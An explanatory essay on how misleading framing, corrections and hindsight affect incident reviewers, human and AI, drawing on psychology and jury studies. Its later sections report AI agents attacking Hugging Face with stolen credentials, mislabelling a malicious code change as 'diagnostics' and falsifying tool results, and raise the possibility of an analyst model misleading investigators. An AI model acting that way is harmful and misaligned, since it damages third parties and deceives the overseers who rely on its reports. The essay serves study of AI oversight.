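Developers and journalists often write that an AI system "tried", "knew" or "decided". Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether such language shifts responsibility from a company to its product. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a system that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies.

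In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on what it "knew" and then "made an error". In the other version, it "was designed to provide" good advice using the company's data, and a dangerous recommendation "was generated" by Dr. A.I. Students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on a scale from 1 to 100.

The average rating for the AI was almost identical in the two versions, at 49.9 and 49.1. When Petersen and Almor took into account students' self-reported experience with AI, they found that only those with little experience held the AI more responsible after the agentive version. This fits the theory that people fall back on human-like explanations when they don't understand how a system works.

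They also concluded that the agentive version reduced the company's responsibility, and warned that such language could help companies escape accountability. Their averages do not support this, since students rated the company at 72.1 after the agentive version and 69.3 after the other. The experiment was small, and most of the students reported very little experience with AI.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* found a clearer effect. People gave an AI system more responsibility for a work when the story presented the system as an artist than when it presented the system as an artist's tool. But readers may be more careful about responsibility when someone has died than when the story is about making art.

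The two versions of the Dr. A.I. story also differed in more than grammar. "Tried" suggests a goal, and "the company's data" reminds readers of the company, while "what it knew" does not. A better test would keep every actor in both versions and change one feature at a time, such as by comparing "Dr. A.I. recommended the cure" with "Dr. A.I. decided to recommend the cure". Researchers could then tell whether readers respond to a verb that names an action or to one that implies the system has a mind.

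## Experiments on corrections and instructions to disregard

When a false claim or a loaded description has influenced the people judging an incident, a review body can correct the claim or tell them to ignore what they should not have heard. Psychologists have tested both methods for decades, and on average each leaves part of the influence in place.

A correction tells people that a claim was false, whereas an instruction to disregard often concerns true information, such as a confession that the police obtained illegally. Someone who keeps relying on a false claim is making a mistake, but a juror who keeps relying on a true confession may disagree with the rule that excludes it.

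### The warehouse fire

The best-known experiments on corrections are by Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported that a closet near where the fire started had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. For some participants, a later message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Others never read about paint or gas.

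Participants then answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions. The questions did not mention the closet, so anyone who brought up the paint or gas did so unprompted. Many people who had read the correction still brought them up, including some who remembered it.

Johnson and Seifert found that people who received the correction immediately drew as many inferences from the false claim as people who received it later in the story. This counts against one possible explanation for those inferences, that people had already drawn conclusions from the paint and gas and failed to revise them all. If that were the reason, an immediate correction should have worked much better than a late one, because readers would have had little time to draw conclusions.

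The correction worked better when it came with another cause for the fire. When the messages said that the closet was empty and also offered evidence of arson, participants relied on the paint and gas less than after the correction alone.

Suppose a newspaper withdraws its claim that the engineer in the invented example switched off the backup. If it prints only that the engineer didn't do this, readers still don't know why the scans were unrecoverable, and the engineer's carelessness remains the only explanation they have heard. A better correction would add that the backup had failed every night because the disk was full.

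A replacement cause only has to be plausible for readers to accept it, so a company could offer one without evidence to draw attention away from a well-supported cause. Investigators who do not yet know the cause should say so, even if some readers will then believe the withdrawn explanation for longer.

### Two explanations of the effect

According to one theory, readers build a mental model of how one event in an incident led to another. If a correction removes the cause, the model has a gap. Readers prefer a complete explanation with a false part to an incomplete one, so they go back to the false part when they need a cause to answer a question.

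The other theory is that memory stores both the claim and its correction, and a question about explosions easily brings gas cylinders to mind. The reader then has to recall the correction and hold back the first answer. A reader who is tired, hurried or distracted may fail to do so.

The benefit of a second cause fits the gap theory well, since arson fills the gap in the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the memory theory, because arson also gives people another answer to recall. The effect of distraction is a better way to tell the theories apart. In its review of earlier research, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports that retractions sometimes backfire when people's attention is divided. That favours the memory theory, since the gap would exist whether or not the reader was distracted. But distraction could also stop people from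 building a new model, so both theories are probably partly right.

A review body can take two precautions when it corrects a claim. It should explain what did happen, so that the correction doesn't leave a gap in the account. It should also put the correction next to the claim wherever reviewers will see it, because they may not recall a correction they read weeks ago in a separate notice.

### How much influence remains after a correction

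In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of corrections, with 6,527 participants in total. On average, false claims still had a small effect after they were corrected. The remaining effect was a correlation of −0.05, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, where 0 would mean that the correction had worked completely.

Results varied widely around the average. Corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when the correction was delayed. The finding about delay doesn't contradict the warehouse experiments, because even their late correction came within a single short story. All three conditions applied to Cruise's "complete stop" statement, since the company had the video, kept repeating the statement, and took ten days to drop it.

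Researchers have recently tested whether conversations with AI chatbots can correct false beliefs better than a printed notice. Rani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a chatbot answered people's own arguments for a conspiracy theory and reduced their belief in it by 22%. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without counterevidence. People evidently responded to the facts and alternative explanations, which fits the warehouse results.

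One experiment followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or AI-generated, discussed them with a chatbot, and judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21% on average while they had the chatbot's help, but by week 4 their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

The immediate gain shows how well people do with correct advice, because the researchers had already removed the six news items that the chatbot misjudged. The later decline suggests that an AI system that checks accounts for reviewers may correct the errors in one report without making the reviewers any better at finding errors in the next. But the study was small, and spotting a fake headline is a different task from disregarding a cause that has been withdrawn.

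None of these experiments tested a correction to a report of an AI incident. We therefore can't learn from them, for example, how many people still think of the agents that attacked Hugging Face as stealing answers after reading that the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer.

### Telling jurors to ignore evidence

Courts were trying to control the influence of information long before psychologists studied it. Sklansky (2015) describes instructions about evidence as a familiar feature of American trials. A judge gives an instruction to disregard when jurors have heard something that the rules of evidence exclude.

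Researchers usually test instructions to disregard evidence on mock jurors, volunteers who read or watch a case and give a verdict. Some never learn of the forbidden evidence, some learn of it without any objection, and some learn of it and then hear the judge tell them to ignore it. If the instruction works, people who heard it should decide like those who never learned of the evidence.

In the 1950s, researchers at the University of Chicago found that an instruction to disregard evidence could have the opposite of its intended effect. They let mock jurors learn that a defendant had insurance. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara 2024) recounts that jurors whom the judge told to ignore the insurance awarded more money than those who heard about it without objection.

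Instructions to disregard evidence do not usually backfire. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the expected direction, and an instruction to ignore it did not effectively remove its influence. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) quotes a passage from the article that calls the remaining effect small but robust.

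Some mock jurors do ignore evidence they are told to disregard, and others overcorrect. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reviews the research and cites experiments in which people who heard both the evidence and the instruction treated the objecting side more favorably than people who heard neither. A reviewer who tries hard to be fair to an engineer after reading an unfair article about her could likewise be too lenient.

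### Why people fail to disregard what they know

Some people don't want to comply with an instruction to disregard evidence. They may think the evidence is good and the rule is wrong, or resent being told how to think. In one experiment that Wistrich and colleagues describe, people who supported a position largely reversed themselves when told they had "no choice" but to agree with it.

Some people try to disregard something and can't, because checking that they aren't thinking about it requires keeping it in mind. When researchers asked students not to think of a white bear, the students thought of one more than once a minute. Later, when they were free to think of anything, they thought of white bears more often than they would have without the earlier effort.

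People who manage to put the information out of mind may already have used it to interpret everything else. Wistrich and colleagues illustrate this with a paragraph about arranging things in groups and not doing too many at once. It is puzzling until readers learn that its title is "washing clothes", and after that they can't read it without thinking of laundry. Similarly, a reviewer who has heard that an AI agent "panicked" may read a quick series of commands in its log as frantic, and forgetting the word later would not undo that reading.

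This last problem is hard for reviewers to notice in themselves. A reviewer can honestly report that the article did not affect the decision, because they remember basing it on the log.

### When giving a reason helps

Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. Which reason the judge gives also appears to matter. In an experiment described by Sandberg and colleagues, mock jurors learned of a secretly recorded conversation that pointed to the defendant's guilt. They convicted more often when the judge excluded the recording because the police had obtained it illegally than when the judge excluded it as unreliable.

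An illegal recording can still show who committed the crime, but jurors have a reason of their own to ignore an unreliable one. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* reports a similar pattern across studies of evidence that favours the prosecution. Such evidence had a stronger influence when the judge gave no reason for disregarding it, or said it had been obtained illegally.

In at least one experiment that Wistrich and colleagues cite, mock jurors were worse at disregarding evidence when the instruction to do so came with an explanation, perhaps because a long explanation keeps attention on the evidence.

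Making people suspicious of why somebody introduced the information has also worked. In two studies, a defence lawyer questioned the motives of the newspaper or prosecutor behind incriminating information. The mock jurors then convicted at about the same rate as people who had never heard the information.

A review body can use these findings honestly only if the reason it gives for disregarding evidence is true. If nobody can confirm that a leaked message is genuine, the chair should tell the panel so, because that is a better reason to set the message aside than "it is outside our terms of reference". But if the message is genuine and merely confidential, calling it unreliable would give the panel another misleading account.

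Sandberg and colleagues tried to combine several remedies into one package. Their mock jurors read about a man who shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence, and they learned of an old conviction that the law did not allow them to consider. The researchers tested four additions to the judge's instruction:

- The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised the conviction because its case was weak.
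- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
- Jurors promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors gave advice on how future jurors could do so.

In a first study, each of 322 participants received one of the 16 possible combinations of the four additions. Only the combination of all four had a significant effect, raising the estimated chance of a not-guilty vote from 48% with no additions to 60%.

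This could easily be luck. Four additions produce 15 possible effects (each one alone, and every combination of two or more). If none of them were real, the chance that at least one test would still come out significant at the usual 5% level is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54.

A second study with 624 people compared the full package with three other conditions. The four groups did not differ significantly overall. The package did significantly better than the plain instruction only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

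People who heard about the old conviction without any objection convicted about as often as people who never heard about it, so there was no detectable influence to remove. The group with the package convicted less often than any other group, including the one that never heard about the old conviction. The package included an extra argument from the defendant's lawyer, so it may have made people more sympathetic to the defendant rather than better at disregarding the old conviction.

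### Limiting instructions

A limiting instruction is harder to follow than an instruction to disregard, because jurors must use the evidence for one purpose and ignore it for another. For example, they may use a testifying defendant's old conviction to decide whether he is truthful, but not whether he committed the crime. The American judge Learned Hand called this a "mental gymnastic" that nobody could perform.

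Wistrich and colleagues cite a 1985 mock-jury experiment by Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks. The judge told participants to use the defendant's previous conviction only to assess his credibility. The conviction made no difference to how credible they thought he was, but according to the study's title, jurors used it "to decide on guilt", which the instruction had ruled out.

A review by Joel Lieberman and Jamie Arndt, which *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* quotes, concluded that most research finds jurors do not follow limiting instructions. At worst, the instructions draw more attention to the evidence. But in one experiment with evidence of similar past acts, a limiting instruction greatly reduced the likelihood of a guilty vote. In another, participants received a limiting instruction about a suspect's old perjury conviction, along with evidence that he was honest. They convicted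 him far less often than people who knew nothing about the perjury. Neither result shows that people can use information for only one purpose.

A safety review can sometimes avoid the problem. If a panel needs the engineer's apology only to establish when she learned of the loss, someone can tell the panel the time and leave out the apology.

### Whether professional judges can do it

Judges know the rules of evidence and have reason to respect them. American law presumes that they can disregard inadmissible evidence in trials without a jury. Wistrich and colleagues tested this presumption on 265 judges at five training conferences.

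Each judge read short cases and ruled on them. One group of judges received only the proper evidence, while another also learned something that the law required them to ignore. In most of the cases, the judges first decided whether to exclude the extra information. For those cases, the right-hand column below covers only judges who excluded it.

| What the second group also learned | Ruling | Judges who did not know | Judges who knew |
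|---|---|---|---|
| An injured man had offered to settle for $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| An injured man had demanded $10 million to settle | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A man suing over a film credit had told his lawyer that he never asked for it | Found for him | 56% | 29% |
| The sexual history of a woman who reported a rape | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
| An injured man had a 14-year-old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
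| A drug offender had endangered a minor, which he revealed under a promise that prosecutors would not use it | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| A police search had found drugs and a murder weapon | Found that the police had grounds to search | 24% | 28% |
| A robbery suspect had confessed after police refused him a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

The settlement offers and demands, the private conversation with a lawyer, the sexual history and the drug offender's statement all clearly affected the rulings. The evidence that the fraud conviction affected them is weaker, since that difference was only marginally significant. The search and the confession had no detectable effect.

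The figures in the right-hand column change little when the judges who admitted the evidence are included, so the results are not explained by the judges who excluded it being unusual. Of all 36 judges who heard the conversation with the lawyer, 10 (28%) found for the man who was suing. Of all 48 who heard the sexual history, 8 (17%) convicted.

The judges might also have been able to ignore the information but chosen not to, because they thought a fairer result mattered more than the rule. This is plausible in the case of the man who had privately admitted that he had no case, but Wistrich and colleagues point out that it explains the settlement results poorly. It is hard to think of a principle of justice that would lead judges to halve one award and nearly triple another because of a negotiating position. More probably, the figures influenced them without their noticing.

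The results for the search are surprising because the case was a direct test of hindsight bias. Judges who knew that the police had found a murder weapon were hardly more likely to approve the search than judges who had to decide before the search. With fewer than 50 judges in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only a 57% chance of detecting one of 20 points.

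If the result is real, one reason may be that judges already have a rule of thumb for common situations, such as refusing a search when an officer claims only to have smelled drugs, so the outcome cannot change their answer. Wistrich and colleagues also noticed that the two rulings judges got right were the ones a higher court would be most likely to examine on appeal. They doubt that respect for constitutional rights explains the pattern, because judges should take a client's conversations with a lawyer just as seriously.

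Either explanation would be useful to safety reviewers, who could set their criteria in advance or expect someone to check their reasoning. But the researchers proposed both after seeing the results, and the experiment provides no evidence for either beyond the pattern they were meant to explain.

An earlier study of judges used a case closer to an incident review, in which the defendant had made safety improvements after an accident. Courts often exclude such improvements as evidence of fault. The judges could not disregard them, even though they knew that another judge had ruled them inadmissible, and the effect was similar to that on ordinary adults. Reviewers of the Replit deletion risk the same error, because the company separated its test and live databases afterwards. The change shows that separation was possible, but it is poor evidence of what Replit's engineers should have known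 before the deletion.

### Remedies for hindsight and outcome bias

The simplest remedy for hindsight bias is to warn people about it. In the 1970s, Fischhoff described the bias to participants and urged them to avoid it, without much success.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested a more specific instruction in 1995. Participants judged whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Most of those who decided before any flood thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost, while most of those who decided after one thought the city had been negligent. Instructions meant to counter hindsight bias made no significant difference.

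People are less prone to hindsight bias when they have to give reasons for another outcome. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's history and three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct, and then estimated how likely they would have thought it without knowing. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to support each of the three diagnoses with evidence from the history.

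Asking people for more alternatives can increase hindsight bias instead of reducing it. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people for either two or ten thoughts about how the war between the British and the Gurkhas could have ended differently. Those who listed ten showed more hindsight bias. They found the task difficult, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that no other ending had been likely.

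A reviewer of OpenAI's June alert could therefore list one or two harmless explanations that the on-call staff might reasonably have considered, with the evidence for each. A long list of everything the alert could have meant might leave the reviewer more convinced that the real meaning was obvious.

This exercise may do less against outcome bias. Lea's participants held staff more responsible after a death without rating the death as more avoidable, so making the outcome seem less predictable might not have changed their ratings of responsibility. Knowing the right principle does not seem to be enough either. Baron and Hershey's participants agreed, when asked, that the outcome should not affect how they rated a decision, but it still affected their ratings.

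### How far the results apply to safety reviewers

Most participants in these experiments read a short text and answered within minutes, with nothing at stake. Even the judges ruled on invented cases at a conference. Safety reviewers have more time and usually have to justify their conclusions in writing. They also have more opportunity to be misled, since they may spend weeks exposed to press coverage and colleagues' opinions.

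The results for judges show that expertise does not reliably protect people from the influence of information they should disregard. Discussion within a panel might help, but the evidence is mixed. Some experiments cited by Wistrich and colleagues found that mock jurors followed instructions better after deliberating, while another found that they followed them less well. A panel member who mentions the forbidden information can remind the others of it.

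Probably the most important difference is that a reviewer can look for better evidence. Participants in the warehouse experiments had no way to find out what caused the fire, and jurors cannot collect evidence themselves. But a reviewer who learns that an account was wrong can often find out from the log what happened, which supplies the replacement cause that a correction alone lacks.

This advantage disappears when the record contains little other evidence. In a 1973 experiment that Wistrich and colleagues cite, an inadmissible recording influenced mock jurors despite the judge's instruction to disregard it when the other evidence against the defendant was weak. When the other evidence was strong, the recording made no difference to the verdict. A misleading claim is therefore likely to matter most, and an instruction to ignore it is least likely to work, when outsiders judge an incident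 like the Replit deletion without a public log.

The only dependable method is to keep people from seeing the information before they decide. Courts try to do this for juries, but judges cannot easily do it for themselves. The method has a drawback in a safety review, because a fact that would bias one judgment may be essential to another. For example, the fact that customers lost 41,000 scans is unnecessary for judging whether the engineer was right to grant access, but whoever decides how urgently to repair the backup needs to know it.

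## AI reviewers and the accounts they read

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research read only a small part of the record of the attack on Hugging Face themselves. They left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models behind the attack. Much of what the investigators reported about the attackers' motives therefore began as AI-written accounts.

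### Why people could not read the transcripts

Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. Wijk and two colleagues had six days at OpenAI. They also had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files.

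The investigators used the AI analysts in stages. In a "sweep", the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as an attempt to deceive a human. It listed the relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another analyst read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote a report with the most noteworthy examples. The investigators read reports like these and looked up some of the passages themselves.

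The work used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, and the analysts produced well over a thousand pages. These pages were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings, so the investigators had to take a good deal on trust. A model had usually selected each example, explained it and judged its importance before the investigators saw it.

### Adopting the agent's point of view

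Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face. The agent labelled the change "isolated diagnostics" and described it as a temporary network check. The analyst that wrote this up did not clearly state that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, which made its analysis "substantially misleading".

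The investigators asked another analyst to review the case, and it was even more lenient than the first. It suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because the agent had the approval of the other agents on the message board and, for all the agent knew, of the repository's owner. But the other agents were attacking Hugging Face too, and an agent using stolen credentials had little reason to assume that the owner approved.

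Wijk and colleagues had no specific evidence that either analyst understated the deception on purpose. A simpler explanation is that a transcript consists largely of the agent's own words and the results of its commands, and includes nobody from Hugging Face who could object. An analyst who borrows the agent's vocabulary will call the change "diagnostics" unless they ask what the change did.

AI models that predict court decisions have a related problem. These models usually get the facts of a case from the written judgment. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) argues that such narratives often lean towards guilt, and that the models inherit the prosecution's perspective. They are too harsh, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was too lenient, but in both cases the model adopts the point of view of the text it reads. The paper proposes adding AI agents that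 act as lawyers. An investigation could similarly tell one AI reviewer to argue Hugging Face's side, rather than ask it for a second opinion.

This tendency affects some of the investigators' findings more than others. They reported that agents very rarely reasoned about deceiving people, but the model that searched for deception also failed to describe a false label as deceptive. Their finding that about 700 agents joined the attack is more reliable, because a model needs less judgment to recognise an attack on Hugging Face's servers. The bias may not always favour the agents. The investigators also worried that the analysts had made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

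### What the investigators could check

The analysts also made ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third, which was free to search for anything interesting, made many claims that failed on closer inspection, although it did find some real conflicts between agents.

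Better prompts helped somewhat, but the investigators believed a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

Checking by hand catches false hits more easily than missed cases. A sweep for agents that considered warning a human produced ten hits, of which the investigators counted only three to six as real. They could rule out the false ones by reading ten passages, but to find a case the sweep had missed, they would have had to read the transcripts. They found a few misses by luck. For instance, the sweep for falsified tool results overlooked those of the agent that founded the message board.

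The best checks compared the analysts' work with an independent answer. The transcripts did not give the times of individual actions, so an analyst helped build a method for estimating them. The investigators asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found the estimates accurate to within a few minutes. To test whether they had nearly all the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 random messages from the board and had an analyst search for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. A person can verify a match like that, but has no independent answer to use when checking whether an agent meant to deceive someone.

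Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. The model had already cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught one. Using a model from another developer might have reduced this risk, though that model could have had its own biases. An agent that expects an AI system to judge it, as these agents did, could also mislead an honest analyst by tailoring what it writes to that reader.

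Despite all this, the investigators were probably right to use AI analysts. They wrote that an investigation like theirs would otherwise have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Three people reading by hand would have made fewer mistakes about the transcripts they read, but they could have read only a few.

### Judges that trusted an incomplete register

One investigation cannot show how much a misleading text changes an AI reviewer's verdict, because nobody ran the same review without the text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) makes that comparison for *AI judges*, which are models that people use to check or grade the output of other AI systems.

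The test used the technical standards of the internet, which engineers publish as numbered documents and often replace with newer ones. Each judge received a question about which document applied on a certain date, an answer that cited one, and the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents. The abstracts didn't include any sentence saying that one document replaced the other. The judge had to catch answers that cited a document after a newer one had replaced it.

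In some runs, the judge also saw a line from a register of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the 48 replacements from this register, so it wrongly listed the old document as "in force" in those 24 cases. The table shows how many of the 24 wrong answers each judge caught.

| Judge | No register | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
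|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini caught 23 of the 24 errors without the register but only one with it, even though the evidence it had used to catch them was still there. The four judges together missed 77 errors when they had the "in force" line. For 75 of those, they reported no finding at all, so a person reading the results would have seen nothing to follow up.

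The wording "no replacement recorded" is true, because the register contained no replacement, but it did not restore the lost catches. An omission from an official-looking source can therefore mislead an AI judge even when the source states nothing false.

Trusting the register worked well when it was complete. With a correct register, three judges caught all 48 errors and Gemma caught 47. The judges' mistake was to trust a register with gaps just as much, and they had no warning of the gaps unless the researchers gave them one.

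A warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the judges, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but few for Gemma. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude returned to the level it had reached without the register, but it had lost only eight catches, too few for a firm conclusion.

The warning also brought back false alarms. Some newer documents only update an older one, which stays in force. Without the register, GPT-5.5 wrongly called the older document replaced in 8 of 48 such cases. It made no such mistakes with the "in force" line, but made eight again with the warning. Shah and colleagues infer from this that the judges went back to ignoring the register instead of weighing it against the texts. That may be right, but the judges couldn't know which lines were wrong, and a careful person who learned that the register had gaps would also have trusted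 its correct lines less.

The researchers later gave the judges a way to report that the register conflicted with the texts. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, so it had apparently passed many of them silently because the reply form had no place to report the conflict. The other judges used it three times at most. AI reviewers of incidents should still be given this option, because it takes almost no effort to add and at least one model needed it.

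These results come from one collection of documents, and all three commercial judges have successors. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with a different random half of the register missing, and every judge again caught fewer errors with the register than without it. The size of the drop depended on which entries were missing, so the table is a poor guide to which judge is best.

### Earlier scores, false assurances and labels

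An AI judge can also see an earlier judge's score, either as a tag on a revised answer or as a label from a previous step in an automated process (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026). *Anchoring* is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number already seen. According to Shah and colleagues' summary of this research, judges moved their scores towards the earlier ones, and telling them to disregard those scores did not remove the effect.

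Suppose one AI reviewer rates a security alert as minor, and the rating is still in the file when a second reviewer opens it. If the second reviewer also rates it as minor, their agreement is weak evidence that the alert was minor. The organisation would learn more by deleting the first rating before the second review than by asking the second reviewer to ignore it.

Assurances from a software tool can have a similar effect. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), AI models look for security vulnerabilities in code, and some prompts include notes from static analysis, in which a program searches code for faults without running it. Shah and colleagues cite work by Liu and Gao in which false assurances from static analysis made AI auditors miss vulnerabilities, and instructions in the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. They also cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which agents' tools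 returned corrupted results. For every tool tested, the agents adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time, and they rarely warned the user about the conflict.

These findings matter for incident reviews because an AI reviewer often works from other tools' output. If a monitoring program reports "no unauthorised access", the reviewer may stop looking for it, even when the same prompt includes a log that shows it.

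Labels that carry no evidence have also shifted verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) asked GPT-4o and a Gemini model to compare pairs of texts labelled with made-up dates or sources, and then swapped the labels. Both models preferred texts dated 2025 to those dated 1950. On one set of texts, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. Swapping "human" and "LLM" (large language model) as the source shifted Gemini's verdicts by 22%. GPT-4o also favoured texts attributed to an "expert" over those attributed to an ordinary human.

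The paper calls such a judge silent because its explanation does not acknowledge the label. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still useful because swapping labels and running the judge again can show whether a label mattered, even when the explanation never mentions it.

Newer models resist some anchors. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, showed models a number that supposedly came from an unrelated random-number generator, then asked them for factual quantities. The number was the true answer either multiplied or divided by 1.5. For a true answer of 300, a model would see 450 in one run and 200 in another.

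Jhang measured the effect with this index:

ln(answer after the high number ÷ answer after the low number) ÷ ln(high number ÷ low number)

The index is 0 if the model gives the same answer both times and 1 if its answers move as far as the anchors do. Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run on a personal computer, scored about 0.95, which corresponds to answers of roughly 440 and 204 in the example. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small averages.

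The scores may be low partly because the models had already learned the answers. Jhang downgraded the tests on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash for this reason. A model that has learned a river's length doesn't need a random number to estimate it, but it can't look up how serious an incident was. In other research that Jhang cites, Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in models that reason before answering, but Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor.

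### Hindsight and instructions to ignore the outcome

Jhang also tested hindsight, using 90 short everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. For example, an item might describe a glass at the edge of a table and ask how likely it is to fall and break. In some runs, the model answered without knowing the outcome. In others, it was told that the glass broke and asked how likely this had seemed beforehand. In half of these, the model was also told to set the outcome aside and judge "from the situation alone".

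When Jhang told the models to set the outcome aside, several showed the reverse of hindsight bias. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at both settings Jhang ran, rated the known outcome slightly less likely than they had without knowing it. The shift was at least 0.3 percentage points in one Gemini setting and at least 2.4 in the other, with the other two models in between. Some mock jurors overcorrect in a similar way, but Jhang does not claim that the models did so for the same reason.

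The instruction lowered Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points and those of Gemini's high setting by 0.9 points. But there was little hindsight bias to remove, because these figures imply that even without the instruction, Gemini rated the known outcome as less likely than it originally had, and Sonnet's estimates were at most about two points above its original ones.

Asking for more thought did not reliably help. To try to reduce bias, Jhang told the models to give five estimates with weights instead of a single number. This raised the estimates for known outcomes by 4.5 points in Gemini's high setting, and Sonnet's also rose. In a later test, the models had to calculate the overall chance of success from the same facts, given as either success rates or failure rates. The correct answer was the same for both wordings, but asking the models to attach weights to their estimates widened the gap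 between their answers by 3.9 points.

These results for current models are encouraging, but they do not show that AI reviewers are immune to hindsight bias in a real investigation. The situations were short, and the models may have seen them in training because they came from a public dataset. Jhang also suggests that random variation in the first estimates could have contributed to the negative shifts.

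The experiment did not include questions about blame either, so it provides no evidence about outcome bias. Researchers could test for this bias by giving AI reviewers the hospital incidents from Lea and colleagues' study and comparing how often the reviewers recommend punishment after each outcome.

Earlier tests of hindsight bias in AI models used a simpler comparison. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) counted a shift towards the true value as hindsight bias. The paper is a historical reference because the models available in 2024 are several generations old.

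The outcome is easier to withhold from an AI reviewer than from a human judge, because someone can delete it from the file and start a fresh copy of the model. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to discrimination and to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and reports that blinding reduced both.

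A model may still have learned the outcome in training. *HindsightBench* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to suggest trades as though it were September 2008. The model can silently use what it learned about the financial crisis that followed. Similarly, a model trained on news from late July 2026 could use information about what followed OpenAI's June alert, even if the file it receives stops on 27 June.

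HindsightBench tests for this using the model's behaviour, without access to its training data. It covers 15 models from seven companies, and a full audit of a mid-priced commercial model cost $19 to $30. A review team could use a test like this to choose a model whose knowledge ends before the incident. The team may not need one for a little-known incident at a small firm, because the outcome is unlikely to be in any training data.

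### Why some misleading text has more effect

AI judges do not follow everything they read. Shah and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues in which judges given a wrong reference answer often ignored it. This is hard to reconcile with the judges that accepted a wrong line from a register, since a reference answer also looks official.

A model may resist a claim when it already has information that contradicts it. That would explain the random numbers, and perhaps the wrong reference answers if the judges could answer the questions themselves. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini could work out nearly all the replacements from the texts and still followed the register.

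The difference may also depend on whether the text seems to answer the judge's question. If a line reads "in force", the judge has no need to compare the two documents. If the same line is called an unverified note, the judge has a reason to compare them. A random number does not even look like an answer. This explanation fits most of the results, but nobody has tested it directly, and Shah and colleagues write that they cannot explain why their judges deferred to the register.

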